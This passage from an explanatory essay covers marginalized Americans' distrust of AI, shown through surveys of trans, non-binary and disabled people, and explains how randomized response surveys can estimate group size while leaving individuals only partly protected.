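Trust affects who will take part in this work. Oliver Haimson, who also led the 2021 survey on content moderation, studied attitudes to AI after trans people he interviewed about augmented reality kept bringing up their distrust of AI. His team surveyed 742 people in the United States, combining a nationally representative group with extra trans, non-binary, disabled and racial minority participants, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked participants whether they viewed AI positively, expected to use it, and thought it would improve their lives or work.

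Non-binary people had the most negative attitudes. Trans people as a whole were significantly more negative than cisgender people, and disabled people more negative than non-disabled people. Among disabled participants, the difference was clearest for those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions. Women were more negative than men.

In The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?*, Haimson says that non-binary identity involves rejecting categories, while AI works by sorting things into them. That may be part of the explanation, but these results show people's attitudes, not the reasons for them. Experience of biased software can't be the whole explanation either, because Black participants viewed AI more positively than white participants did, despite well-documented racial bias in these systems. Haimson suggests that this may reflect hope or pragmatism and does not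 mean that AI works well for Black communities.

A smaller survey found a similar divide among queer people. In *I had nobody to turn to*, 33.3% of trans respondents felt positive about chatbots overall, compared with 72.5% of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83.3% of non-LGBTQ+ respondents. Yet 61.9% of trans respondents used one at least daily, so more than a quarter of them used chatbots daily without feeling positive about them. The percentages are rough because only about 60 respondents were LGBTQ+, but they show that frequent use is poor evidence of trust.

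Some people refuse the technology for reasons that better accuracy would not address. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) studied queer artists in the United States who resist generative AI. The artists were more comfortable with AI doing support work than making art. They came largely from communities with anti-capitalist values, so others, such as full-time screenwriters, may think differently. People who won't use a tool are unlikely to join a bounty or correct its mistakes, so evaluations that rely on users will miss many of its strongest critics.

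### Can anyone prove harm without the data?

The argument for collecting data on identity is that nobody can measure a disparity between groups without knowing who belongs to them. Without that data, companies could dismiss every complaint, such as those about Meta's suspensions of queer accounts, as an isolated mistake. Ovalle and colleagues are wary of collecting it but also describe the lack of it as an obstacle. They criticise the US National Science Foundation for delaying questions about sexual orientation and gender identity that queer scientists had asked for. Queer in AI runs its own anonymous survey, in which every question is optional.

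Proving disparities across a population requires collecting sensitive personal data, but many harms can be proved in other ways. A controlled audit can test the effect of adding a disability to an invented CV without collecting anyone's medical history. A single applicant can show that an employer refused her request for captions. Neither method measures how many people a product has harmed, which regulators often need to know before they act.

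Some techniques estimate a group's size without recording who belongs to it. In one version of a method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, everyone secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they are queer. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say yes. If π is the true share of queer people, then

share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5π

so π = 2 × (share answering yes) − 1

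If 540 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate is 8%. The coin tosses raise the margin of error to about 6 percentage points, from less than 2 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. An auditor would need a much larger sample to compare how a tool treats the two groups.

The protection is also incomplete. If 80 of the 1,000 people are queer, all 80 say yes, along with about 460 of the others. Someone who saw the answers would know that each person who said yes had about a 15% chance of being queer, up from 8%. Police in a country that punishes homosexuality might consider that reason enough to investigate.
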